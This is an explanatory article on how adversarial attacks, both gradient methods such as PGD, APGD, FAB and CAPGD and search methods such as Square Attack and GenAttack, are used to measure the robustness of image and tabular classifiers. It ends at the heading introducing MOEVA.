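# Combining gradient and search-based adversarial attacks to evaluate the robustness of classifiers

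## What does an attack-based robustness test measure?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "cat" or "lorry", or a loan application "will repay" or "will default". Most modern classifiers compute a score for every class and output the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has modified, within stated rules, so that the classifier gives it a wrong label. Researchers estimate a classifier's robustness by running attacks, which are programs that search for adversarial examples, and counting the inputs on which every attack fails.

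Attack programs fall into two families. Gradient attacks use calculus to work out which small changes to the input push the classifier towards an error. Search-based attacks try modified inputs and keep the promising ones. Some test suites combine the two. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a combined suite for image classifiers. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) introduced CAA, which combines them for tabular data such as loan records.

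### Threat models

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows about the model. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for robustness tests, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide the threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

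An attack usually aims to make the classifier assign any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. In some applications, only one kind of error matters to the attacker. For example, the author of a malicious program wants a detector to classify it as harmless.

For images, the standard way to limit the attacker's capabilities is a distance. Let $x$ be an original input with correct label $y$, and let $g_k(z)$ be the score that the classifier gives to class $k$ on input $z$. Then $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if

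$$\arg\max_k g_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad d(x,z) \le \varepsilon .$$

The number ε is the perturbation limit, and the set of all inputs within distance ε of $x$ is the ε-ball around $x$. Most papers use one of two distances. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the input, and the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which combines the changes across all values. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, a common ℓ∞ limit is 8/255. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each value by at most 8.

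The ball is meant to contain only changes too small to alter a picture's true class, so any change in the predicted label counts as the classifier's mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that the ball is a crude description of real attackers, but defend it by arguing that a model that fails inside it will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too. They do not claim that a model that holds up inside the ball will also hold up under those threat models.

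An attacker with white-box access has the whole model, including its internal weights and any built-in defence. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be the scores for each class or just the final label. Security engineers usually assume that the attacker knows how a system works, a rule that goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, and robustness evaluations mostly follow it. Gradient attacks normally need white-box access and search-based attacks need only the outputs, so a developer testing her own model can run both.

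### Domain constraints

In tabular data each input is a row of named features, and distance alone does not settle which changes make sense. A row can lie very close to the original and still describe something that cannot exist. Simonetto and colleagues therefore require a modified row to satisfy domain constraints as well, which they sort into four types:

- immutability: features that the attacker cannot change
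- boundaries: the lowest and highest value of each feature
- type: whether a feature is continuous, discrete or categorical
- feature relationships: numerical relations that must hold between features

One of their datasets contains public records from the American lender Lending Club, and the classifier predicts, when a loan is requested, whether the borrower will repay it. They treat the 19 features the lender controls as immutable, keep each feature between its minimum and maximum in the training data, and require 10 relationships between features to hold, 7 of them non-linear.

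Suppose, for example, that an applicant asks for $12,000 over 36 months and the classifier predicts default. The attacker may lower the amount, but cannot change the credit grade the lender assigned, or choose a term of 36.4 months if the lender offers only 36 or 60. If the row also holds the monthly instalment, the attacker must lower that to match the new amount. A smaller loan with the old instalment might fool the classifier, but no such loan could exist. When an attack returns an invalid row, Simonetto and colleagues count the attack as failed and the classifier as correct. They also limit the ℓ2 distance between the original and altered rows to 0.5.

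### Robust accuracy and its upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. The quantity that one would like to know is the true robust accuracy, under the best attack that the threat model allows. For $n$ test inputs it is

$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{z \in S(x_i)} \mathbf{1}\left[\,g \text{ labels } z \text{ as } y_i\,\right],$$

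where $S(x_i)$ is the set of allowed versions of input $x_i$ and the bracket equals 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. An input contributes to the sum only if the classifier labels every allowed version of it correctly. With ε = 0 the only allowed version is the original, and robust accuracy equals clean accuracy, the ordinary share of correct answers.

The minimum is hard to estimate by random sampling. A few hundred or a few thousand random samples are often enough to estimate an average, but the worst case may occur only in a tiny part of the ball. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. Checking every allowed version is possible in principle but usually infeasible.

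An attack is a substitute for that exhaustive check. It returns one modified version of each input, and the tester looks at the label. Call the attack A. The test inputs then divide into those with no adversarial example, those with one that A finds, and those with one that A misses. A's robust accuracy counts the last group as safe along with the first, so

$$R_A = R^{*} + m_A ,$$

where $m_A \ge 0$ is the share of inputs on which A misses an existing adversarial example. Any attack therefore gives an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Goodfellow (2018), in *New CleverHans Feature*, a report on a software library of attacks, puts the same point in terms of errors. If an attack fools the model, the model can be fooled on at least that input. If the attack fails, nobody knows whether another attack would have succeeded. (Mathematical proofs can bound robust accuracy from below, but only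 for some models.)

An attack can fail on a large share of the images that have adversarial examples. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaced every colour value in an image with a row of ones and zeros. Its developers combined it with adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples, and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) reproduced the 80% with the developers' attack, then got 30% with a better attack on the same kind of model under the same limit. The developers' attack had therefore missed adversarial examples for at least 50% of the test images.

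Low measured robust accuracy is as much a sign of a strong attack as of a weak classifier. A classifier measured at 50% may be more robust than one measured at 60% if the attack misses more adversarial examples on the second.

### Counting over several attacks

Since every attack misses something, testers run several. Such a set is an attack ensemble, and its rule is the worst case for each input: an input counts as broken if at least one attack breaks it. The average comes afterwards. If $f_A(x)$ is 1 when the classifier survives attack A on input $x$ and 0 when it does not, the ensemble's robust accuracy is

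$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x}\min_{A} f_A(x), \qquad\text{and not}\qquad \min_{A}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} f_A(x).$$

The expression on the right is the result of the single best attack, and it can never be lower than the one on the left. Athalye and colleagues recommended the per-input version in passing. Goodfellow named it attack bundling and worked out how much using the single best attack can overstate robustness. If each of 100 attacks breaks only one of 100 inputs, a different one each time, then each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 99%, but together they break every input and the robust accuracy is 0%. To give the true robust accuracy, the single best attack must be optimal on every input, while the ensemble needs only one suitable attack for each input.

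With two attacks the arithmetic is simple. Let A break a share $a$ of the inputs and B a share $b$. The share that they break together is $a + b$ minus the share that both break, and this gives

$$\max(a,b)\ \le\ \text{share broken by A or B}\ \le\ \min(1,\,a+b).$$

Suppose a classifier labels 100 inputs correctly before any attack, and attack A breaks 60 of them while attack B breaks 70. If the successes are nested, B breaks all 60 inputs that A breaks and 10 more. If they overlap as little as possible, both attacks still break 30 of the same inputs, because 60 and 70 add up to 130 and there are only 100 inputs.

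| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Broken by the ensemble | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested successes | 60 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Least possible overlap | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 | 100 | 0% |

The two attacks have the same success rates in both rows, but the classifier's measured robustness is 30% in one row and 0% in the other. An attack's success rate alone therefore does not show whether it is worth including in an ensemble. That depends on how often it succeeds on inputs where the other attacks fail, so the tester needs a record of each attack's result on each input.

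As Goodfellow notes, the rule also assumes that the attacker can try everything and then use whatever worked. An attacker with little time may not be able to do that, and if the classifier has random components, an input that succeeded once may fail when the attacker sends it again. The ensemble's figure describes the model's weak points under the threat model but does not predict how often a particular attacker would succeed.

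### The two families, and gradient masking

A gradient attack starts with a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output gets worse. The attack computes the derivative of this loss with respect to every value in the input, moves the input a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves it back into the ε-ball if it has left, and repeats. Gradient attacks are fast because one forward and one backward pass through the network give a direction for all the thousands of values in an image at once.

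A search-based attack proposes modified inputs, runs the classifier on them, and keeps the candidates whose outputs come closer to an error. Random search repeatedly alters one candidate, while a genetic algorithm maintains a population and produces new candidates from the better ones. Neither needs derivatives, so both can work with non-differentiable models, such as decision trees, and non-differentiable domain constraints. Search-based attacks need many trials. In AutoAttack, Croce and Hein allow each run of a gradient attack 100 steps and the search attack 5,000 queries.

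Gradient attacks are fast only when the gradient gives them a useful direction. Some models have gradient masking, which means their gradients are useless to an attacker even though adversarial examples exist. For example, if a classifier first rounds every colour value, a tiny change to the input usually leaves the rounded values unchanged. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere, and a gradient attack has no direction to follow. Slightly larger changes still alter the rounded values, and the adversarial examples remain. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) lists other forms, such as gradients that point the wrong way or are too noisy, and notes that a developer can cause masking unintentionally.

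Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. They got around masking by training a substitute model on the target's outputs, attacking the substitute, and using the resulting inputs against the target. Against one adversarially trained model, a direct gradient attack succeeded on about 10% of inputs. The same method applied to the substitute produced inputs that fooled the target about 39% of the time, even though this attacker had less access to the target.

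Two years later, Athalye and colleagues showed how common gradient masking was. They examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven, including thermometer encoding, relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking that follows from the way a defence is built. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) still counts masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective and later breaks.

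Search-based attacks can help detect gradient masking. A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so gradient attacks should succeed at least as often as search. Carlini and colleagues regard the opposite result as strong evidence of masking, and it is one of five warning signs that Athalye and colleagues had listed. The signs are useful, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that they do not cover every case. If a model shows none of them, its robustness may still come from masking. Search-based attacks can also fail. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, the most common cause of failure for gradient-free attacks was randomness in the classifier. Many of these attacks also rely on the classifier's scores, which a defence can hide or coarsen.

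A gradient attack alone quickly gives an upper bound on robustness, but the bound may be far too high, and a tester can't tell this from the number. A search alone takes much longer and, on an image classifier with usable gradients, will probably break fewer inputs. Running both can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged. Whether the improvement justifies the extra computing time depends on how many inputs one kind of attack breaks and the other does not.

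## How do gradient attacks work, and when do they fail?

Most gradient attacks on classifiers are variants of projected gradient descent (PGD), which Croce and Hein called the most popular white-box attack in their 2020 AutoAttack paper. Later attacks keep PGD's basic loop but change the step size, the loss, or how domain constraints are handled.

### Projected gradient descent

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the loss and $S$ the set of allowed versions of an input, which for images is the part of the ε-ball with valid colour values. Let $P_S$ be the projection onto $S$, which replaces any point outside $S$ with the nearest point inside it. PGD repeats the update

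$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta\, d^{(k)}\right),$$

where η is the step size and $d^{(k)}$ is a direction computed from the gradient. A run goes as follows:

1. The attack starts at the original input or at a random point in the ε-ball.
2. A forward pass through the network gives the loss, and a backward pass gives its gradient.
3. The attack turns the gradient into a direction. Under an ℓ∞ limit it keeps only the sign of each entry, and under an ℓ2 limit it scales the gradient to length 1.
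4. It moves a distance η in that direction and projects the result back onto $S$.
5. After a fixed number of iterations, the tester checks the label.

The sign rule follows from the ℓ∞ distance. If no value may change by more than η, and the loss is roughly linear over that distance, the loss rises most when every value moves by the full η in whichever direction increases the loss. Suppose a colour value starts at 100 and may change by at most 8, the step is 2, and the gradient stays positive. The value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The next step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108.

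The user has to choose the step size η, and the best choice varies between models. Croce and Hein tested one CIFAR-10 model on which PGD left 17.04% robust accuracy with a step of ε/10 and 4.39% with a step of 2ε. On another, the small step left 1.89% and the large one 9.67%. Using either step for both models would have overestimated the robustness of one of them. More iterations don't solve this, because with a fixed step the loss usually levels off early, and PGD has no way to adjust when it does.

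### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein designed for AutoAttack, sets the step size automatically. The user chooses only the number of iterations. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD step and then mixes it with the previous move:

$$u^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + \eta^{(k)} d^{(k)}\right),$$

$$x^{(k+1)} = P_S\left(x^{(k)} + 0.75\,(u^{(k+1)} - x^{(k)}) + 0.25\,(x^{(k)} - x^{(k-1)})\right).$$

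The second line adds momentum. It gives the new step a weight of 0.75 and the previous move a weight of 0.25, which steadies the attack while its steps are large.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ball, so a colour value can cross from one edge to the other in a single step. APGD then considers halving the step at certain checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations. Each later gap is shorter than the one before by 3% of the total, until the gaps reach a minimum of 6%. With 100 iterations, this puts the checkpoints at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The long first stretch gives the attack time to explore the ball, and the later, closer checkpoints let it settle on one region. APGD halves the step at a checkpoint if either of two conditions holds:

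- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. At iteration 22, this means 16 steps or fewer.
- The attack did not halve the step at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

The second condition detects runs that cycle without making progress. An attack could raise the loss on three steps out of four, lose the gain on the fourth, and keep passing the 75% test. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also continues from the point with the highest loss so far.

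Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The six versions combined three step sizes with and without momentum, and every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. It reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the PGD version that was most often the best. The average gain over a well-chosen fixed step is therefore less than one percentage point, but APGD has the practical benefit that nobody has to find that step. On the two models where different fixed steps worked best, APGD reduced robust accuracy to 4.48% and 1.90%, close to the result of the better step in both cases.

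### The loss

Changing the loss made a larger difference than changing the step. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is also the loss that most classifiers minimise in training. The raw scores $g_k(x)$ that a network produces before it converts them into probabilities are its logits. For an input with correct label $y$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -g_y(x) + \log \sum_j e^{g_j(x)},$$

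where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to class $k$. Its gradient is

$$\nabla \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla g_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla g_i .$$

If the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so every term in the gradient is close to zero. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the signs of the gradient, so small values would not matter in exact arithmetic. But computers usually store these numbers in single precision, which rounds very small values to exactly zero, leaving the attack with no sign to follow.

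A developer can make the cross-entropy gradient vanish without changing any predictions by multiplying the logits by a large constant. For example, if a classifier outputs logits of 10, 6 and 2, and the first class is correct, the second class has a probability of about 1.8% and the gradient is usable. Multiplying the logits by 50 gives 500, 300 and 100. The ranking is the same, but the second class now has a probability of about $e^{-200}$, which single precision stores as zero. The gradient then vanishes, although the same inputs are still adversarial.

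Croce and Hein found this problem in a real CIFAR-10 classifier, published by Atzmon and colleagues in 2019. They divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 and ran 100 iterations of PGD on the cross-entropy loss for each version, with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack work. Since the division doesn't change the predicted labels, the model's true robust accuracy was the same in all four runs.

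A better step size does not help when the gradient is zero. On the full test set, this model has a clean accuracy of 81.30%, and its accuracy was still 78.94% under each of the six versions of PGD and under APGD when they used the cross-entropy loss.

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss. Let $g_{(1)} \ge g_{(2)} \ge g_{(3)}$ be the three highest logits. Then

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\,\frac{g_y - \max_{i \ne y} g_i}{g_{(1)} - g_{(3)}} .$$

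The numerator is the correct class's logit minus the largest other logit. Multiplying all logits by a positive constant $a$ multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by $a$, which cancels. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither of them. In the example above, the loss is −(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(500 − 300)/(500 − 100) = −0.5 after it, and the gradient is also the same. The loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified input and is positive only when the input is misclassified.

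AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to raise the logit $g_t$ of one chosen wrong class above that of the correct class:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y) = -\,\frac{g_y - g_t}{g_{(1)} - (g_{(3)} + g_{(4)})/2}.$$

The denominator has to change because the target class might have the third-highest score. With the old denominator, the loss would then be −1 everywhere nearby, so its gradient would be zero. The attack runs once for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On the Atzmon model, APGD with the revised loss left robust accuracy at 41.16%.

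The older, simpler CW (Carlini-Wagner) loss also works on that model. It is the largest logit among the incorrect classes minus the correct class's logit. It still depends on the scale of the logits, but it involves no exponentials, so its gradient does not vanish when the classifier is confident. The best of the six PGD versions left 40.21% robust accuracy with the CW loss and 44.45% with untargeted DLR. The case for DLR rests on the whole set of models, where CW was up to 21 percentage points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

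Measured robustness can depend heavily on the loss the attack uses. On a CIFAR-10 model that Pang and colleagues published in 2020, robust accuracy under APGD was 89.48% with cross-entropy and 0.00% with targeted DLR. Cross-entropy is still useful against classifiers with random components. An input that such a classifier narrowly misclassifies on one run may be classified correctly on the next, and maximising cross-entropy keeps reducing the classifier's confidence in the correct class. In all nine of Croce and Hein's tests on these classifiers, robust accuracy under APGD was lower with cross-entropy than with DLR.

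### FAB

The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) looks for the smallest change that alters the label, where PGD looks for the highest loss within a given limit. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, describe a loop built on the decision boundary, the surface where the classifier switches from one class to another. At the current point, FAB approximates the boundary with each rival class $l$ by a flat surface, whose distance is

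$$\frac{|g_l(x) - g_y(x)|}{\lVert \nabla g_l(x) - \nabla g_y(x) \rVert_q},$$

with $q = 1$ for ℓ∞ and $q = 2$ for ℓ2. It picks the nearest surface and projects both the current point and the original input onto it. The next point is a weighted average of the two projections, moved slightly past the surface, so the search stays close to the original. When the label changes, FAB moves 10% of the way back towards the original input and continues from there. At the end, three quick search steps along the line to the original input shorten the change a little further. There is no step size to choose, and one run gives a result for every value of ε. Rescaling the logits multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, and Croce and Hein prove that it leaves FAB's output unchanged. On the Atzmon model FAB left 40.73%, slightly less than targeted DLR. It can also fail badly. On a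 model by Chan and colleagues it left 58.13%, where APGD with targeted DLR left 0.53%.

### Gradient attacks under domain constraints

On tabular data, an attack must also produce a valid row, and plain PGD does not ensure this. In *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021) ran PGD against a neural network trained on the Lending Club data. The attack fooled the classifier on 22.20% of the rows, but none of the altered rows were valid. They then used a mathematical solver to look for a valid row near each result. The solver often found none within the distance limit, and none of the valid rows it did find fooled the classifier.

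Their own attack, Constrained PGD (CPGD), includes the constraints in the loss. It translates each constraint $\omega_i$ into a penalty that is zero when the row satisfies the constraint and grows with the size of the violation. The attack then maximises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \ell(x, y) - \sum_i \mathrm{penalty}(x, \omega_i),$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss. The translation follows fixed rules:

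| Constraint | Penalty |
|---|---|
| $a \le b$ | $\max(0,\ a - b)$ |
| $a = b$ | $\lvert a - b \rvert$ |
| $a$ must be one of several values | distance from $a$ to the nearest of them |
| both of two constraints | sum of their penalties |
| at least one of two constraints | smaller of their penalties |

On the same Lending Club network, CPGD produced a valid row for 61.68% of the inputs and fooled the classifier on 22.03%, but did both at once on only 9.85%. It never succeeded on a classifier trained on CTU-13, a network traffic dataset with 360 relations between features. Each relation adds a term to the loss, and Simonetto and colleagues attribute the failure to the gradients of these terms pointing in different or even opposite directions.

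Constrained Adaptive PGD (CAPGD) is the gradient-based part of CAA. Simonetto and colleagues combined CPGD's loss with APGD's momentum, initial step size of 2ε, checkpoints and conditions for halving the step size. CAPGD runs from both the original row and a random point in the ε-ball. The original row is valid, but the area around it may contain local optima where every row is invalid. The random start gives the attack another chance to avoid them.

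The other addition is a repair operator, which CAPGD applies after every step. For each constraint that defines a feature by an equation, the operator calculates the right-hand side and overwrites the feature with the result. In the Lending Club data, the monthly instalment $I$ depends on the loan amount $A$, the monthly interest rate $r$ and the number of months $T$:

$$I = A\,\frac{r(1+r)^T}{(1+r)^T - 1}.$$

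A loan of \$12,000 over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of \$398.57. Suppose a gradient step lowers the amount to \$11,400 and the instalment to \$392.00. The step changes the two features separately, so they no longer satisfy the instalment equation, which gives \$378.64 for a loan of \$11,400. CPGD's penalty would be based on the \$13.36 difference, which the attack would have to remove gradually over later steps while also trying to fool the classifier. The repair operator instead sets the instalment to \$378.64 at once, which reduces the penalty for this equation to zero. However, this moves the instalment further from its original value, and the repair comes after the projection onto the ε-ball. A repaired row can therefore exceed the distance limit, and CAA's final check rejects it if it does.

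Simonetto and colleagues compared CPGD and CAPGD on five neural network architectures and four datasets. On URL, a dataset of features of legitimate and phishing web addresses, the TabTransformer model's robust accuracy was 91.9% under CPGD and 10.9% under CAPGD. On the Lending Club data, the RLN model's robust accuracy was 68.3% under CPGD and 0.2% under CAPGD. Neither attack succeeded on any input in the CTU data. On the other three datasets, CAPGD's smallest gain over CPGD was against the STG model on Lending Club, where robust accuracy was 66.4% under CPGD and 55.5% under CAPGD. Across all the tests, CAPGD succeeded on every input where CPGD did.

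The comparison put CPGD at a disadvantage, because each gradient attack had only 10 iterations. CPGD divides its step size by ten on a fixed schedule, and in a 10-iteration run it does so after every step. The first step is ε/10, the second ε/100, and so on. If each direction has length 1, as in standard ℓ2 PGD, all the steps together cover about a ninth of ε. CAPGD can cross the whole ε-ball in its first step. With the 1,000 iterations CPGD had in the 2021 tests, the same schedule would allow 142 steps of ε/10 before the first reduction. Some of the 81-point gap on URL may therefore come from using this schedule in such a short run.

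Simonetto and colleagues also ran an ablation, a test in which they removed one component of CAPGD at a time. These are four of the 20 models, with robust accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset and architecture | Full CAPGD | No repair | No original start | No random start | No adaptive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 10.9 | 10.9 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| Lending Club, TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.3 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 44.4 |
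| Lending Club, TabNet | 6.3 | 30.4 | 33.1 | 10.8 | 7.3 |
| WiDS, TabNet | 10.2 | 10.1 | 20.7 | 17.5 | 42.3 |

Repair made a difference only on the Lending Club data, probably because it acts only on equations that define a feature, while the relations in URL are inequalities and if-then rules. Adaptive steps had the largest effect on most models, up to 32.1 points on WiDS with TabNet, but only 1 point on the Lending Club data with the same architecture. Removing a starting point also halves the number of runs, so part of the resulting loss may reflect less computation.

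On the URL model in the first row, the four losses add up to about 26 points, far less than the 81-point gap between CAPGD and CPGD. Either the components can partly compensate for one another's absence, or something the ablation didn't test, such as CPGD's shrinking steps, explains much of the gap.

### Which failures can a better gradient attack cure?

Vanishing gradients are the easiest failure to fix when they come from rounding, as with the Atzmon model. The tester only has to change the loss and doesn't need to know how the model works.

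Poor local optima are harder to deal with. A gradient attack increases the loss from its starting point and can stop where every small step lowers it, even though an adversarial example exists elsewhere in the ball. Large first steps, random restarts and multiple target classes all reduce this risk. For one CIFAR-10 model, Qin and colleagues reported 52.81% robust accuracy using a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 steps per image. Croce and Hein later reached 52.85% in 900 steps using APGD on the targeted DLR loss.

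None of these measures guarantees success. On a few models, PGD with a fixed step of 2ε did better than APGD. Steps that large make the attack jump around the ball, and Croce and Hein compare it to an informed random search. With the cross-entropy loss, it reduced the accuracy of one model by Wang and Zhang to 61.03%, while APGD reduced it only to 67.77%. This suggests that the loss was a poor guide to finding adversarial examples. Targeted DLR reduced the same model's accuracy to 29.73%.

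Gradient masking that comes from the design of a defence usually needs an attack written for that defence. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three kinds and offer a remedy for each:

| Kind of masking | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | an operation without a useful derivative, such as rounding | replace the operation with a smooth one in the backward pass |
| Stochastic gradients | random changes to the input or the network | average the gradient over many random draws |
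| Vanishing or exploding gradients | a long loop of calculations before the classifier | rewrite the input in terms of new variables that avoid the loop |

Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation is the remedy for shattered gradients. Many defences clean up an image before classifying it, changing it only slightly. The attack runs the real cleaning step in the forward pass, but in the backward pass it acts as if the step had returned the image unchanged. The gradient is then slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more iterations. Using the approximation in the forward pass too works much less well or not at all. Athalye and colleagues used this technique to reduce the robust accuracy of thermometer encoding without adversarial training to 0%.

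AutoAttack can handle randomness by averaging 20 gradients per step, but a standard attack cannot work out a substitute for an unfamiliar operation. Somebody has to notice the masking and study the defence. Besides search beating gradient attacks, Athalye and colleagues list four warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- A much larger ε does not lead to many more successes.
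- An attack with no distance limit fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

Improving a gradient attack helps only up to a point if the model is discontinuous. Xiao and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the input changes. They reported 52.4% robust accuracy. APGD lowered this to 39.99% with cross-entropy and 32.34% with targeted DLR, while FAB failed on every image. Square Attack, the search-based attack in AutoAttack, lowered it to 20.44%, and with more queries and restarts it reached 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

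Non-differentiable constraints can also make gradient attacks fail. As a defence, Simonetto and colleagues added new features to the Lending Club data. Each one records whether exactly one of two existing features is above its average, and a row is valid only if this value is correct. This rule has no useful derivative. CPGD's success rate fell from 9.85% to zero, but a genetic search still succeeded on 80.43% of the rows, so the defence had mostly blocked the gradient attack without removing the adversarial examples. A repair operator can restore a feature that follows directly from the others, but it doesn't help the attack find which changes to those other features would fool the classifier.

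Gradient attacks don't work on random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A forest's output is constant over small regions and jumps between them, so an attack has no gradient to follow. Simonetto and colleagues could not run CPGD, their gradient attack, on any of their four random forests. The genetic search found valid adversarial examples on all four, with success rates between 5.41% and 41.51%.

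## How do search-based attacks work, and what do they cost?

A search-based attack doesn't use derivatives, so it has to run the model many more times than a gradient attack. Square Attack makes random changes to a single image. GenAttack and MOEVA are genetic algorithms, which combine the best of many candidates. MOEVA also handles the domain constraints of tabular data.

### Square Attack

Andriushchenko and colleagues designed Square Attack in 2020, and it is the only search-based attack in AutoAttack. It measures progress by the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class:

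$$m(z) = g_y(z) - \max_{k \ne y} g_k(z).$$

A negative margin means that the classifier mislabels $z$. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attack runs as follows:

1. It covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. In each stripe it shifts every colour channel up or down by the full ε, at random.
2. It picks a square at a random position and a random direction for each colour channel. Inside the square it sets the change to +ε or −ε accordingly.
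3. It runs the classifier on the new image. If the margin has fallen, it keeps the square. Otherwise it goes back to the previous image.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the margin is negative or it has no queries left.

Suppose the margin is 1.5 and a square lowers it to 1.3. The attack keeps that change. If the next square would raise the margin to 1.4, the attack discards that square and tries another.

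The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. A square that covers a share $p$ of an image $w$ pixels wide and high has a side of $\sqrt{p\,w^2}$ pixels, rounded to a whole number. On a CIFAR-10 image of 32 by 32 pixels, a share of 5% gives a 7 by 7 square, and halving $p$ three times reduces the side to 3 pixels. Large squares change the margin a lot and make quick progress early on. Later, when most large changes would undo earlier gains, small squares can still improve the attack.

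The block shape suits convolutional networks, the usual kind for images and the kind the attack was meant for. These networks pass small square filters over the picture and combine neighbouring pixels. If the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent, much of it cancels inside a filter, while a uniform shift across a block passes through. The attack uses the full ε everywhere for the same reason that PGD uses the sign rule. When the limit applies to each value separately, a smaller change usually wastes some of it.

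### GenAttack

A genetic algorithm gives each candidate in its population a fitness, a number that rates its quality, and fitter candidates are more likely to become parents of the next generation. Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *GenAttack*, applied this method to image classifiers. Their attack is targeted, so it tries to make the classifier choose one particular wrong class $t$. If $p_k(z)$ is the probability of class $k$, the fitness is

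$$F(z) = \log p_t(z) - \log \sum_{j \ne t} p_j(z).$$

Since the probabilities add up to 1, this is the logarithm of the target class's odds. It is negative as long as the target has a probability below 50%. On CIFAR-10 the attack uses a population of six:

1. It makes six copies of the original image and adds random noise to each, within the ε-ball.
2. It runs the classifier on all six and computes their fitness. If the fittest image already gets the target label, the attack stops.
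3. It carries the fittest image over to the next generation unchanged. For each of the other five places it draws two parents at random, with better odds for fitter images.
4. It builds a child by taking each colour value from one of the two parents. This is crossover.
5. It adds random noise to about 5% of the child's values, which is mutation, and moves any value that has left the ε-ball back to the edge. Then it returns to step 2.

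An image's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to $e^{F/\tau}$, where the temperature τ controls how strongly the attack favours fitter images. At a temperature of 1, $e^{F/\tau}$ equals the odds of the target class. An image that gives the target class a probability of 20% has odds of 0.25, and one that gives it 5% has odds of about 0.053, so the first is almost five times as likely to become a parent. The fitter parent should also contribute more values in crossover, but the published formula divides one parent's fitness by the sum of both, which favours the weaker parent when both fitnesses are negative. Alzantot and colleagues probably meant to use the selection probabilities instead.

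GenAttack succeeded on 96.5% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with a median of 804 queries per success, or about 134 generations of six queries each. The earlier black-box attack ZOO succeeded on 93.3% and needed a median of 2,064,798 queries. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one value at a time, which takes two queries per value. A complete estimate for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels would take 536,406 queries, though ZOO reduces this by estimating only some of the values at each step. GenAttack does not estimate the gradient and only compares the six images in each generation to find which is best.

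GenAttack uses no gradients, so it also got past defences that block them. Against bit-depth reduction, which rounds the colour values, it still succeeded 93% of the time on CIFAR-10, although the median number of queries rose to 2,796.

### MOEVA

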